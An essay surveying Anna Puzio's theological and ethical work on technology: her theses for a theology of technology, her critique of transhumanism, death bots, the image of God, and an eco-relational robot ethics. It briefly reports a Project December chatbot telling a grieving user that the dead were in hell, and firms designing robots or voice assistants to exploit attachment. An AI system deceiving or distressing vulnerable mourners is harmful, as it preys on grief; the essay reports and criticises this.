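# Anna Puzio on theology, religion and artificial intelligence

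## Who Anna Puzio is and why Puzio wants a theology of technology

Anna Puzio is a German philosopher and Catholic theologian who writes on the ethics of technology and on philosophical anthropology, the study of what a human being is. Puzio studied philosophy, Catholic theology and German studies in Münster and Munich, and completed a doctorate at the Munich School of Philosophy in 2021. The thesis, which became the book *Über-Menschen* (2022), examined how transhumanists understand the human being. Transhumanists want to transform people through technology, for example by ending ageing or death. In AI and Faith's *Featured Interview*, Puzio says the choice of subject came from a long interest in what a human being is, a question people now tend to answer by comparing themselves with machines.

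Puzio then had research stays in Frankfurt, Vienna, Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, and a post at the University of Twente in a Dutch programme on the ethics of socially disruptive technologies. Older profiles such as 4TU's *Anna Puzio* still list Puzio at Twente. According to Institut für Rechtsmedizin's *Dr. Anna Puzio*, Puzio is now a postdoctoral researcher in forensic molecular biology at the University of Bern, though the research interests are still those of an ethicist: AI, medical technology, the environment, religious robots, and chatbots that imitate the dead.

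In the August 2023 Jesus.ch interview *Künstlich intelligent nach dem Menschen fragen*, Puzio described the research at Twente as anthropology and ethics from a philosophical perspective, with added social and intercultural perspectives, including those of religions. This gives religion a fairly modest role, whereas the programme Puzio published the same year gives theologians a good deal more to do.

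### Some terms

Theological anthropology studies what a human being is in relation to God, other people and the rest of creation. It relies heavily on the *imago Dei*, the teaching in the first chapter of Genesis that God made human beings in God's image. Theologians can use this teaching to set people apart from machines, but also to find likenesses between them. Kurlberg (2025), in *Digitale Theologie*, describes the theologian Philip Hefner's idea that humans are "created co-creators". Kurlberg also describes a recent book by Ximian Xu, which treats AI as a creation of God's creatures that therefore mirrors the divine in some way.

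A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. A dog has moral status and a car doesn't, so kicking a car wrongs at most its owner. On the properties approach, moral status depends on what a being has, such as consciousness or the ability to feel pain, so we would need to find out whether a robot has such properties. On the relational approach, moral status depends on the relations between beings, or people work it out within those relations, so we would look at how people and robots actually live together. A care robot that feels nothing, but that a patient has lived with for years, has no moral status on most versions of the properties approach but may have some on the relational one. Puzio takes an "eco-relational" approach, a version of the relational one that includes animals and nature.

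### The programme of 2023

Puzio argued for a theology of technology in the introduction to *Alexa, wie hast du's mit der Religion?* (2023), a volume edited with the theologians Nicole Kunkel and Hendrik Klinge. The title takes Gretchen's question to Faust about how he feels about religion, from Goethe's *Faust*, and addresses it to Amazon's voice assistant. Thirteen chapters by theologians and philosophers cover changes in religion, the body, war, the image of the human being and theology itself.

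Puzio calls the project a "theology of technologization", meaning theological work on how technology changes people, society and religion, and sets out ten theses for it. Kutz (2024), in *Der Tragödie erster Teil?*, a review of the volume, describes them as theses on how theology and technology should relate so that each enriches the other. As a set, then, the theses are recommendations, but they rest on claims about the world. Puzio's writings and interviews from these years show fairly clearly which claims support which recommendations.

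In the English version of the introduction to *Theology Meets AI*, Puzio (2023) begins by saying that AI, virtual reality, humanoid robots, reproductive technologies and weapons that aim automatically are no longer speculation, since people already live with them or soon will. Puzio says these technologies leave people in need of orientation on questions such as what separates human from artificial intelligence, or how far anyone should alter a body. Many of these questions also concern theologians, because they involve creation, the image of humanity and the moral status of robots.

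In an earlier article, *Technological and Digital Identities*, Puzio (2021) uses pregnancy to show that technology changes how people understand themselves. A woman's first contact with her child used to be its movements, which only she could feel. Because the law used those movements as a criterion, she had some power to define her own condition. Today the first contact is usually an ultrasound image, which other people can also see, and what the woman feels becomes less important. Puzio adds that new technologies also give women a new form of self-determination, and aims only to show the change, not to judge it. In a more everyday example, people who wear fitness trackers treat the device's reading as fact and their own sense of their heartbeat as possibly wrong.

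The idea of a machine has changed too. Descartes thought of the human body as a machine made of passive matter. In the eighteenth century, La Mettrie extended the comparison to the whole human being and saw matter as active and self-moving. Cybernetics, the twentieth-century study of self-regulating systems, described both organisms and machines as processors of information. Puzio concludes that people have never had one fixed idea of the machine to define the human against, and that technology and social media are therefore places where theology takes shape.

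The examples support the claim about self-understanding well. They give less support for a theology of technology in particular, since a philosopher or a sociologist could use them all, and Puzio draws several from the philosopher Gernot Böhme. Puzio supplies the missing premise in the Jesus.ch interview, which is that theology is meant to connect with the reality in which people live, and does so through its anthropology, practice and ethics. If technology is changing every area of life, a theology with this aim cannot leave technology out. A theologian who sees the discipline mainly as interpreting scripture and doctrine would need a further argument.

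*Theologie muss sich stärker in technologische Prozesse einbringen*, katholisch.at's report on a podcast, states Puzio's demands most plainly. Puzio wants theologians to get much more involved in technological developments, offer people orientation, and bring the Christian view of the human being into the discussion. Puzio sees an opportunity here, because publicly renegotiating what humans are could produce a more inclusive understanding of people and their bodies. Puzio argues that theology has responded inadequately so far and that others have found answers without it. In Puzio's view, a theology sceptical of technology will not stop technologization, and it would lose touch with young people, who cannot imagine life without technology.

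Some of these claims are stronger than others. It is hard to dispute that sceptical theologians will not stop the spread of AI, but it does not follow that friendly ones will steer it. If theology is too weak to stop AI, Puzio needs to explain why it is strong enough to steer it. Part of the answer may be that churches run schools, hospitals and care homes, and decide for themselves what to use there. The point about young people is a guess about church membership, and it could make readers suspect that theologians want AI for their own benefit. The essay *Theolo:KI*, in the online journal feinschwarz, openly asks whether such work is an attempt to revive a forgotten discipline by attaching it to a fashionable subject, and answers yes and no.

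Other demands concern how theologians should work. Kutz reports that in the introduction Puzio quotes one author who wants theology to advocate for the human being of the future and another who wants theologians to be careful with the technical material. The 2021 article adds a critical task, taken from the theologian Elaine Graham, of asking in whose image people design technology: who builds it, which groups are missing, and what assumptions about race or gender go into it. In the 2023 interview, Puzio asks for a reflective middle way between fear and euphoria. Puzio also points to the power of companies such as Meta, and calls it a business strategy when firms present a robot as missing its owner or needing care.

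Lukas Brand's chapter in the volume applies the question "in whose image?" to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Nobody can copy a whole human being, so the designers have to select functions that they consider relevant and can isolate and digitise. The result is an idealised model of a person. Brand worries that people will then start to understand themselves by that model.

Puzio also asks what churches and religious communities could do with AI. The list, as Jesus.ch gives it, is mostly office work:

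- organising events, forecasting, improving processes, strategy and marketing
- analysing, sorting and anonymising data about believers
- generating text and images, composing music, translating, and rewriting texts in plain language
- Bible research and knowledge management

The list also includes virtual and augmented reality, described as a particularly exciting opportunity. Almost any large association could adopt most of this list without a theologian's help. The exception is the use of data about believers. A church that analyses what its members do and believe gains some of the power over people that worries Puzio in technology companies. For this data, the general demand for just and responsible use would have to become a rule about what a parish may store and who may look at it.

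### The Heidelberg study and the mirror

One objection to theological programmes of this kind comes from van Oorschot (2023) in Heidelberg, who mapped the German-language debate in *Theologische Positionen zu Transhumanismus und KI*. A theological database returned nearly 300 publications on transhumanism and AI for the previous three years. If theology was still responding inadequately, as Puzio says, a lack of publications can hardly have been the problem.

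Van Oorschot finds eleven recurring themes. Theologians write about the human being as the creator of the machine, about machines that become like humans, and about humans who resemble machines more and more. They warn of an end to social life, to responsible action and to freedom. They describe machines that control reality, and transhumanists who give up the idea of the world as creation and want to abolish death. The last two themes are the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence supposedly overtakes human intelligence, and transhumanism as a religion or an ideology.

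Van Oorschot then points out that these theologians write little about the technology itself. They list terms like "machine learning" and "neural networks" together but seldom connect them with anything that people use the systems for. Each author's theological anthropology and doctrine of God shape their picture of AI. Van Oorschot calls this a "mirror imaginary" because theologians look at AI and see their own view of humanity. Discussing the singularity also distracts them from questions such as who controls people's data, which the theologian Peter Dabrock considers more urgent. Van Oorschot makes an exception for applied ethics, where theologians do write about the technology in detail, though their work has little contact with the broader debate. The study relies on van Oorschot's own reading and sorting, without counts, so it shows which ideas recur but not how common each one is.

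Van Oorschot cites Puzio's earlier book *Über-Menschen* under several themes and finds its account of transhumanist anthropology convincing, but does not discuss the 2023 volume. The criticism still seems to apply to about half of the new programme.

Puzio openly begins the programme with the mirror question of what distinguishes humans from machines. In the Jesus.ch interview, Puzio says that people faced with technology always reflect on what a human being is, formerly with clocks and now with robots and AI. The 2021 article treats this as an opportunity. Van Oorschot could accept this and still object that a list running from blockchain to reproductive medicine describes no technology closely enough to criticise it. Puzio's remarks on superintelligence have a similar weakness. In August 2023 Puzio dismissed much of the talk about it as scientifically unfounded, but AI has advanced a great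 deal since then, and a theology meant to respond to actual technology would have to argue the point again.

Puzio's programme does better than the debate around it in two ways. Van Oorschot observes that nearly all the theologians in the survey want to keep a categorical difference between human and machine, whereas philosophers of technology tend to look for differences of degree. Puzio is closer to the philosophers. When asked whether the soul is what finally separates people from AI, Puzio replied that this answer ends the discussion very quickly, that humans have already lost their special position in communication, empathy and tool use, and that nobody knows how to demonstrate a soul. Because Puzio isn't defending a fixed border between humans and machines, Puzio has less reason to consider technology only in terms of that border. The volume also takes up van Oorschot's closing question,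 whether human-sounding language about AI creates some of the problems that theologians then try to solve. In one chapter, Katherine Schmidt examines the words "learn", "remember" and "act" and argues that both engineers and laypeople mislead themselves when they forget that these words are metaphors when applied to machines.

### The review, the network and the pope

Kutz, a theologian and engineer in Dresden, calls the volume pioneering work. Kutz finds the chapter by the philosopher Sven Nyholm the clearest. To work out how to treat humanoid robots, Nyholm asks whether they can have morally relevant properties, whether they can imitate them, and whether they can symbolise them. Kutz has few complaints, but one supports van Oorschot. The contributors do not always make clear what they mean by AI or big data, and Kutz would like an engineer's perspective in the next volume. Islamic theology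 is also missing. The praise deserves slightly less weight because Kutz belongs to the network behind the book, as Kutz says in a footnote.

The review also shows how little the contributors agree. Kunkel wants humans to keep meaningful control over weapons that aim themselves, while an Orthodox rabbi and engineer argues from the Bible and its rabbinic interpretation that replacing soldiers with such weapons might benefit human dignity. The historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson blames AI for loneliness, racism and many other social ills, a more negative view than Puzio's middle way. Klinge, Puzio's own co-editor, contradicts Puzio's chapter on religious robots. Authors who accept the call to do theology of technology can evidently still reach almost any verdict on a given machine.

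Puzio, Kunkel and other young theologians founded the Network for Theology and Artificial Intelligence (neth:KI) when few researchers worked on the subject and university chairs paid it little attention. The network is international and interreligious, and it runs conferences and colloquia. The volume grew out of one of its conferences, held online in 2021 because of the pandemic. It is the first in a book series, *Theology and Artificial Intelligence*, meant to give such work its own platform.

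In 2025 Puzio and the ethicist Alexander Filipović also wrote about the new pope and AI. Both were in California at the time, Puzio at Berkeley and Filipović at Santa Clara University in Silicon Valley. Their piece, which PhilPeople lists in German and English, starts from the surprise that the new pope is an American. They write that the news has particular relevance in California and raises the question of AI.

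## What Puzio finds in transhumanist writing and digital afterlife services

Puzio's first large project, *Über-Menschen* (Puzio, 2022), is a close reading of what transhumanists write and how they argue. Earlier research had mostly dealt with transhumanist visions, such as copying a mind onto a computer, which people tend either to welcome or to reject at once. Anyone who wants to transform human beings has to assume something about what human beings are. The title plays on this, since "Übermenschen" means "superhumans" and "über Menschen" means "about human beings".

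Transhumanists have no systematic account of the human being, so Puzio has to piece one together from their statements. *›Superhappiness‹, ›Superintelligenz‹ und ›nichts weiter als ein Haufen Neuronen und Synapsen‹* (Fabricius 2023), which reviews the whole book, lists the six authors Puzio reads: the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey, the sociologist James Hughes, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, David Pearce and Max More, and the designer Natasha Vita-More.

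### The human being as information

Puzio sorts transhumanists' statements into five discourses. On human nature, transhumanists rank nature below technology and want to continue evolution to their own specifications. When they compare people with machines, they pick out certain bodily functions and describe them as information processing, which makes it seem possible to improve those functions or run them on other hardware. In the discourses on genes and neurons, they trace every trait to a gene or a neural process and conclude that whoever can change the gene or process can change the trait. The fifth discourse is about how body and mind relate.

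According to Puzio, these ideas build on one another. Cybernetics prepared the way for the genetic discourse, and genetics for the neuroscientific one. Puzio also objects that transhumanists treat metaphors as literal descriptions. Phrases like "book of life" and "genetic code" suggest that life is transparent and that anyone who can read it can rewrite it.

Puzio finds that transhumanist accounts of body and mind mix dualism (mind and body are two different things), physicalism (everything is physical) and functionalism (a mind is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of). Puzio argues that transhumanists neglect the known problems of these theories and so cannot explain how body and mind work together or what experience feels like.

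The charge of mixing theories is weaker than it looks, because Puzio assembles the position from six people. If one is a dualist and another a functionalist, they disagree with each other, but neither has contradicted himself. Puzio had already noted in a 2020 article, *Zwischen Ent- und Begrenzung*, that transhumanists differ widely and have no common agenda. Even the "Transhumanist FAQ", one of the movement's basic documents, gives several definitions of transhumanism. The charge of reductionism is easier to defend, since a reader can check it against one author at a time.

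### An argument about fear and anger

One example of Puzio's criticism is her discussion of emotions, as Fabricius presents it. Max More writes that "Humanity is a temporary stage along the evolutionary pathway." On the transhumanist view, fear and anger belong to an earlier stage and no longer serve their evolutionary purposes. On this view, because these emotions have a neural basis and technology can change neural processes, people could get rid of them and become "emotionally enhanced". Pearce expects that people could also experience beauty, sex and religion more intensely than anyone can now imagine.

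Puzio answers with a line from the psychiatrist Erwin Straus, that the human being thinks, not the brain. Transhumanists leave out that a brain belongs to a body, and that the body lives in a particular world with other people. A tenant's anger about an unfair rent involves processes in the brain, but the anger is about the rent, and removing the anger would not change the rent.

Pearce could reply that his argument only requires that changing the brain changes feelings, not that a person is a brain. Antidepressants show that this sometimes happens. So Puzio hasn't shown that emotional enhancement would fail. But her objection does undermine the idea that it would obviously be an improvement, because that depends on what people's emotions are about and what people do with them.

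Puzio criticises the transhumanist idea of freedom on similar grounds. Transhumanists defend "morphological freedom", which treats the body as the individual's property, to alter at will. Puzio sees this as a wish to control everything accidental in life, and eventually to abolish death. But social norms influence the choices people make about their bodies, and whoever decides what counts as an improvement also decides who counts as deficient. Puzio thinks that applying these ideas consistently would require selecting among people and come very close to eugenics. In the 2020 article, Puzio describes a paradox in which transhumanists set out to remove human limits but end up limiting human beings, because they start from too narrow a picture of them.

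### The alternative, and the reviewers

Puzio rejects transhumanism as a guide but thinks technology gives people a reason to reconsider what a human being is. She uses Iron Man to introduce the question of where a body ends. In the films, the inventor Tony Stark refuses to hand his armour over to the US government, saying that he and the suit are one and calling it a high-tech prosthesis. Yet he remains a distinct person without it. Pacemakers and cochlear implants raise the same question.

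In response, Puzio draws on the philosopher Don Ihde, who treats technology as part of everyday experience, and on critical posthumanism, a school of thought around Donna Haraway and Karen Barad. Critical posthumanists want to give up a fixed idea of the human being, along with the sharp divisions between man and woman, human and animal, and human and machine. Despite the name, they don't want to replace the human species. In Puzio's inclusive account, a body with an implant is one of many kinds of human body and doesn't have to be measured against a perfect one. Puzio deliberately leaves the account open and doesn't turn it into a system.

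Fabricius praises the book but finds the term "cyborg" unclear, especially in the suggestion that we are all cyborgs already. This criticism seems fair, since Puzio pointed out in 2020 that transhumanists do not say how many technological interventions turn an organism into a cyborg. Haraway uses the cyborg as a figure for blurred boundaries, so she needs no such number, but we learn little about anyone by calling them a cyborg in this sense.

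Fabricius also thinks that the relation between anthropology and ethics needs more work, and this problem is more serious. If human beings have no fixed nature, Puzio can't object that transhumanism would violate it. She has to object on other grounds, such as the harm to people whom others class as deficient.

The book has also drawn harsher criticism. Puzio rejects the German distinction between "Körper", the body as a physical object, and "Leib", the body as someone lives and feels it, as dualistic and speaks only of the "Körper". One charge is that this reduces people to machines from the start and leaves no room for dignity. That charge goes too far, since Puzio devotes part of a chapter to bodily experience and faults transhumanists for failing to capture it.

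Another criticism is that Puzio ignores entropy, the tendency of complex things to decay, which would make immortality impossible. But organisms take in energy and repair themselves, so entropy alone doesn't rule immortality out. Puzio is also asking what transhumanists believe about people, and those beliefs can influence society even if the technology never works. The criticism that the book neglects money and weapons is stronger. Puzio does criticise transhumanists for overlooking socioeconomic differences, but the book has no chapter on either subject, and companies and armies can want enhanced bodies without holding transhumanist beliefs.

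### Philosophy, ideology and Christian hope

Although Puzio is a theologian, the book treats transhumanism mainly as a philosophy. Puzio calls it a philosophical-technological movement and discusses its relation to religion in one part of a chapter. The 2020 article, which covers religion in more detail, describes how transhumanists borrow religious motifs, such as paradise and the end of suffering, but move them into this world. According to the FAQ, transhumanism is compatible with religious belief and can also take over some functions of religion by scientific means. Hughes tries to reconcile it with Buddhism, and a Christian Transhumanist Association has existed since 2013. Many other transhumanists use religion as an example of the irrationality they have left behind.

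In the book Puzio also describes transhumanism as having the character of an ideology, drawing on Hannah Arendt, who identified three totalitarian elements in ideologies: an emphasis on constant movement, independence from reality and experience, and a method of proof that derives everything from one premise. Puzio finds all three in transhumanist writing and speaks of "proto-totalitarian" aspects. Arendt, however, was writing about movements that ruled states, whereas Humanity+, the main transhumanist organisation, claimed about 6,000 followers when Puzio wrote the 2020 article. Puzio can show that transhumanists argue in a similar way to those movements, but not that they would govern in the same way.

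A theologian could also have started from hope, as Parviz (2025) does in *Christian Hope and Transhumanism*. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas held that people hope for a future good that is difficult but possible to reach. Christians hope for eternal happiness with God and rely on God's help to reach it. Parviz applies Aquinas's account to transhumanist hope and considers whether it might be partly compatible with Christian hope. He concludes that Christians cannot hope for what transhumanists hope for, because it cannot count as good for humanity.

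Everything therefore depends on what is good for human beings. *Why Christians Should Not Embrace Extreme Transhumanism* (2025), from the same journal issue, gives one reason for doubt. If each person consists of a living animal, replacing the animal's organic parts with inorganic ones could kill it, and nobody could excuse the death as an unintended side effect.

Parviz and Puzio both reject transhumanism, but their arguments can persuade different readers. Parviz's argument depends on an account of the human good that followers of Aquinas share. Puzio's objection to reductionism doesn't require belief in God, so an atheist neuroscientist could accept it. Parviz, however, can say what Christians should hope for instead. Puzio takes up that subject in the work on death bots.

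### Joshua Barbeau's chatbot

Puzio (2023) begins *When the Digital Continues After Death* with the case of Joshua Barbeau, who built a chatbot modelled on his dead fiancée, Jessica. He used Project December, a website Jason Rohrer created in 2020 where people could talk to chatbots with different personalities. It ran on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Barbeau built his own chatbot because he was dissatisfied with the ready-made characters. Puzio reports that he had long conversations with it and found comfort in them while grieving.

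Puzio distinguishes such chatbots from the immortality that transhumanists want. "Strong" artificial immortality would transfer a person's consciousness to a new medium. A death bot offers only the "weak" kind, a representation that isn't conscious, so Jessica did not live on in Barbeau's computer. Companies sometimes blur this difference, as when LifeNaut tells users they can back up their minds. *Digital afterlife*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, connects the industry's image of humanity with the transhumanist wish to overcome human limits.

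In a later article in *AI and Ethics*, Puzio examines death bots through three "lenses" from Christian ethics: anthropology and relationality, vulnerability and deception, and justice for humans and Earth. Many of Puzio's points from 2023 fit under these headings, and Barbeau's case is a good example to apply the lenses to.

**Anthropology and relationality.** The chatbot Barbeau talked to was made from Jessica's past. Puzio argues that people's opinions and identity belong to a particular time and place, so nobody can learn from a chatbot what Jessica would think today. Unlike an old letter, though, a chatbot answers, and a mourner can become attached to it and suffer a "second loss" if the company goes bankrupt. Puzio also asks how such conversations change relationships with the living. This is close to the objection to Pearce, since a pattern of words leaves out Jessica's body and the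 world she lived in. *The immortal quasi-person*, an article based on Catholic anthropology, likewise concludes that an avatar of a dead person isn't a person, but still sets out to formulate rules for design and pastoral care. Puzio discusses AI and personhood in a separate chapter.

**Vulnerability and deception.** Barbeau built the chatbot himself, so nobody tricked him about what it was. Puzio doesn't condemn all deception, noting that few people worry when Disney characters deceive children. She judges deception by how well hidden it is and what purpose it serves. In 2022 Amazon advertised a version of Alexa that read to a child in the voice of a dead grandmother, and Puzio warns that young children would not understand that the grandmother was dead. Adults may understand this and still be vulnerable, because a company can use their guilt or longing to raise prices.

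Another Project December user, Christi, had a much worse experience. According to the ERLC, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, Christi asked a simulated dead person what kind of people it had met. It answered that they were mostly addicts, and that they were in hell. Christi backed away from the computer. The company charges $10, warns that the program may help or hurt, and tells people to use it at their own risk.

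Nobody could have learned from the website which of the two users would find comfort. An ethicist can examine a product to find out what the company promises, what data it collects and whether it warns its customers. To find out how mourners fare, researchers would have to follow many of them over time and compare them with mourners who use no death bot. Puzio asked for psychological research in 2023. *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’* raises the concern that a death bot can interfere with grieving, in which mourners are torn between acknowledging a loss and denying it. Whether death bots soothe or complicate grief is still debated, according to *The imaginary nature of human-AI relationships*. Barbeau's case also dates from GPT-3, and language models have become far more capable since then, so a death bot today could probably comfort or mislead him more effectively.

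**Justice for humans and Earth.** Puzio considers the consent of the dead central, and Barbeau could no longer ask Jessica for hers. Other people could also use an avatar to make a dead person appear to support causes they never supported. Justice for Earth concerns the electricity, water and minerals that computing requires. One chatbot needs little of these, but demand could grow quickly. In 2023 Puzio imagined uploading a grandmother, then wanting to add the grandfather and perhaps her dog. If companies keep all of them available indefinitely, later generations will bear part of the burden.

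### What changed after 2023, and Moltmann's hope

The 2023 article doesn't discuss the environment and covers religion only briefly. Puzio contrasts the Christian afterlife, which means salvation and closeness to God, with a digital one that people make and control themselves. Puzio adds that followers of Shinto, for whom objects can have a spirit, may see death bots differently, and that religious bereavement support will have to reach the platforms where people grieve. Puzio also discusses opportunities at length, including recordings of Holocaust survivors and QR codes on graves that link to photos and memories.

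In the later article, Puzio approaches death bots through Christian ethics, asking whether they are compatible with Christianity and whether they are meaningful at all. Puzio observes that companies are taking over mourning, where religions long played a central role, but still looks for ways death bots could benefit religious communities. *Resurrecting the Digital Dead* (2026) also uses theology to examine the ethical boundaries of such technology, but draws on the thinkers of the Russian Religious Renaissance.

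Puzio closes with Jürgen Moltmann's idea of hope. Moltmann, the German Protestant theologian who published *Theology of Hope* in 1964, bases Christian hope on God's promise, which Christians see in the resurrection of Jesus. This hope comforts people about another world and also leads them to change this one, because people who expect God to overcome death and injustice stop accepting them as final.

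Puzio speaks of "a hope grounded in the present". Moltmann's emphasis is slightly different, since he starts from the promised future and draws conclusions for the present. For a Christian in Barbeau's position, both versions lead to much the same conclusion. Jessica's future depends on God, so the chatbot doesn't have to keep her alive, and the mourner can judge it by whether it helps now. An atheist cannot use this part of the argument, but the points about consent, deception and prices do not depend on it.

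## The image of God, personhood and the moral status of AI

In criticizing death bots, Puzio assumes that a chatbot is not the person it imitates. That criticism leaves open whether a machine could matter morally for its own sake, and whether it could have what Christians believe sets human beings apart. Theologians usually approach the second question through the *imago Dei*.

### Three readings of the image

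Genesis does not define the image of God. Theologians have interpreted it in three main ways, and in 2002 the computer scientist and theologian Noreen Herzfeld compared these interpretations with different approaches to building AI.

Augustine and Thomas Aquinas located the image of God in a capacity, above all reason. On this reading, a machine that really reasoned could bear the image. A theologian who wants to exclude the machine has to show that it only appears to reason, or that the image requires something more, such as a soul. This reading also raises doubts about whether newborns bear the image, since they reason very little. Followers of Aquinas reply that newborns have a rational nature even while they are unable to use it.

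Many biblical scholars read the image of God as a task. Ancient kings set up statues to represent their rule in distant provinces, and in Genesis God creates humans and immediately puts them in charge of the animals. A robot that looks after cattle does some of this work, but on this reading that isn't enough to make it an image of God, because God gave the task to humans.

The Swiss theologian Karl Barth understood the image of God as a relationship, with God and between human beings. On this reading, a machine's abilities matter less than whether it can really take part in a relationship, which is hard to judge because a chatbot can produce most of the outward signs. The theologian Marius Dorobantu uses a relational reading to defend human distinctiveness. He grants that AI might one day match human intelligence but expects it to remain very unlike a human being. People are limited and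 vulnerable, and in his view these weaknesses make their personal relationships possible. His argument would still hold if AI became more intelligent than humans. But chimpanzees are also vulnerable and need one another, so to distinguish humans from them, Dorobantu still has to appeal to God's call to humans in particular.

Church bodies have taken firmer positions. In a 2019 statement of principles on AI, the Southern Baptists' ERLC said that no one should assign human worth, dignity or moral agency to technology. The Vatican's 2025 note *Antiqua et nova* describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it, and reserves moral agency for human beings. It also bases human dignity on creation in God's image rather than on skills, so acquiring every human skill would not give a machine human dignity.

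Neither position quite settles the moral status of AI. Most Christians believe that dogs are not made in God's image but still think it wrong to torture them. A machine could in principle have a similar status, without human worth but with some claim to moral consideration.

Puzio (2024), in *A NAO Robot Performing Religious Practices*, asks whether robots can have souls, whether they belong to creation, whether they could count as *imago Dei*, and how they affect people's understanding of the image. She does not answer these questions, and warns that some may be speculative and distract from the real issues between people and robots. Elsewhere in the article she names some of those issues, such as deception and the racist or sexist assumptions that designers build in. The example of the dog supports her to some extent, because an ethicist can ask how to treat a machine without first deciding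 whether it bears God's image. But whether a machine bears that image still matters to a church that bases all human dignity on it.

### From properties to shared action

In *Not Relational Enough?*, Puzio (2024) develops her own "eco-relational" approach to robot ethics. "Eco" comes from the Greek word for house. Puzio prefers it to "environment" because that word puts humans in the middle and everything else around them. She pictures people, animals and robots as sharing the house.

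She begins with the properties approach, whose defenders disagree about which property gives a being moral status. Robert Sparrow chooses the capacity to suffer, while others choose consciousness or cognitive ability. Puzio objects that any list of typically human traits will leave out some humans. She also adopts objections from the philosopher David Gunkel. Philosophers have no agreed definition of consciousness, and even if they had one, they could not look inside another being to check for it. People have also wrongly denied that women and slaves could reason and that animals could feel.

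These objections show that the properties approach is hard to apply, but that doesn't make it false. The case of animals partly supports it. People who denied that animals feel were factually wrong, and their error mattered because the animals could suffer.

Gunkel and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh had already proposed a relational alternative. People meet a robot, come to treat it as a companion, and then credit it with feelings, so the properties are an effect of the relationship, not the reason for it. Puzio calls this the "as-if properties approach" and considers it too modest. Her first objection is that a robot may appear one way to one person and differently to another. Ethics can't depend wholly on such appearances, and the concept of dignity exists to protect every human life however others see it. Her second objection, which gives the article its title, is that the properties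 people project onto robots are still human ones, and that the human and the robot remain two separate individuals who happen to meet.

*Dangerous liaisons* (2025) makes a criticism similar to the first complaint. If people can't take the moral appearance of social AI at face value, they need a further basis for deciding which relationships confer moral status. A company can design a robot to seem lonely, which Puzio herself has called a business strategy.

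Puzio bases her alternative mainly on the work of the philosopher Glen Mazis, who draws on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty. Many birds find their way back to a nest through their body's sense of what is around them. Researchers call this a mental map, though the birds don't consult a map. Puzio concludes that we should always consider intelligence together with a particular body and its surroundings, so it makes no sense to call a dolphin unintelligent because it can't operate a computer.

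She then describes properties as activities, better expressed by verbs than by nouns. People know and learn partly with their bodies, as when a pianist remembers a piece with the hands. They also know and learn together with non-human things. Much of what we now regard as human intelligence would not exist without computers.

Replacing nouns with verbs doesn't remove the old question, though. Whether a robot feels is just as hard to determine as whether it has sentience. Puzio's examples from technology are calculation, language, memory and intelligence. They make a good case that machines have their own kinds of abilities, but such abilities are not usually the reason people object to kicking a dog.

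Puzio turns last to action, with the example of surgical robots such as the da Vinci system, which a surgeon controls from a console. The robot gives the surgeon a better view inside the body, allows finer movements and changes how the surgical team communicates. Puzio calls such an operation a "co-action" or "hybrid action", meaning that something new emerges that we can't divide into the surgeon's part and the robot's part. She thinks this suggests a form of non-human agency.

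The concept of autonomy changes as well. People with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, can switch on a light by imagining the movement while a brain-computer interface reads their brain signals. The user has to learn how to do this, and user and device adapt to each other. If this counts as acting autonomously, autonomy can't mean independence from other things.

Puzio says less about responsibility. She discusses F. Allan Hanson, who speaks of "joint responsibility" between people and technology but gives the human will a special role, and Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argues that an ultrasound image puts parents in the position of having to decide about an abortion, though it doesn't make the decision. Neither treats a device as a moral agent in its own right. Puzio thinks the traditional concept of responsibility has to change, but leaves open how a being that is always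 entangled with others can still be accountable. If a surgical robot injures a patient, the hospital needs to know whether the surgeon, the manufacturer or the maintenance firm was at fault. The idea of co-action may help investigators look at all of them, but it doesn't provide a way to divide the blame.

### Jecker and Gellers

The philosopher Nancy Jecker likes much of the article but calls its position "extremely relational". She doubts that everything in the mind is relational, because every experience seems to include, before any reflection, a basic awareness that it is one's own. In *Towards an Eco-Relational Approach*, Puzio (2024) replies that humans live in relation to others from the beginning, so the idea that consciousness emerges independently of others is highly speculative. This reply concerns the origin of consciousness, so Jecker could accept it and still maintain that an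 experience such as a toothache is felt only by the person who has it.

Jecker also objects that if non-humans are part of what humans are, there is no "pure" human left for a robot to replace, and the result is a jumble. Puzio agrees that there are no pure humans, since nobody could live without bacteria, insects, plants and other people. She denies that the result is a jumble, because she wants to keep the differences between beings and respect each one's "own way of being".

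When Jecker connects the approach with the transhumanist idea of merging with machines, Puzio answers that people are already bound up with technology and that this isn't transhumanism. She hopes that a sense of kinship will counter the fear of a superintelligence as a separate and hostile power. But kinship is a weak reason for calm, because people can depend on a system and still suffer harm from it, and greater dependence could make the harm worse.

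Their main disagreement is about practice. Jecker suggests that a relational account might be true as metaphysics while law and everyday ethics go on holding individuals to account. Puzio wants law and everyday ethics to become relational too, and cites legal scholars who are already moving in that direction. Eva Bernet Kempers sees a new category between person and thing emerging for animals in European law. Kamil Mamak argues that criminal law should protect relationships with robots, and Diana Mocanu proposes partial legal capacity for AI. But Puzio concedes in a footnote that most of these proposals still centre on humans and that many depend on properties such as sentience. The proposals show that lawyers can think beyond persons and things, but not that they need the eco-relational approach to do so.

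Joshua Gellers, author of a book on rights for robots, criticises Puzio for starting from single concepts instead of a whole ethical system such as deep ecology or care ethics. He also thinks she overlooks disagreements within environmental ethics and within Ubuntu, an African tradition of thought about personhood and community. Finally, he argues that she misrepresents earlier relational work. For example, Coeckelbergh writes of properties as they appear "to us", and Gellers takes "us" to include non-humans.

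In *From an Eco-Relational Approach to Ecologically Responsible Robot Ethics*, Puzio (2024) replies that she wanted to criticise robot ethics from within, without imposing another theory on it, which is a fair defence of the method. She finds the wider "us" interesting but vague, and asks how it would work.

Gellers's remaining criticism, that the approach is "not ecological enough", is more damaging, and Puzio accepts much of it. She agrees that robot ethics should be ecologically sound but says this is easier to demand than to develop. For example, a mine that supplies metal for care robots might pollute a river. The robot, the patient and the river all belong to the house, and Puzio has no rule for choosing between them. She says herself that researchers still have to work out which relationships are valuable.

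### The funerals for Aibo

After production of spare parts for the robot dog Aibo ended, the dogs gradually broke down, and their owners held funerals for them. Puzio cites the funerals as evidence of how attached people become to robots. She doesn't work out what anyone owed the dogs, but the three approaches would lead to different answers.

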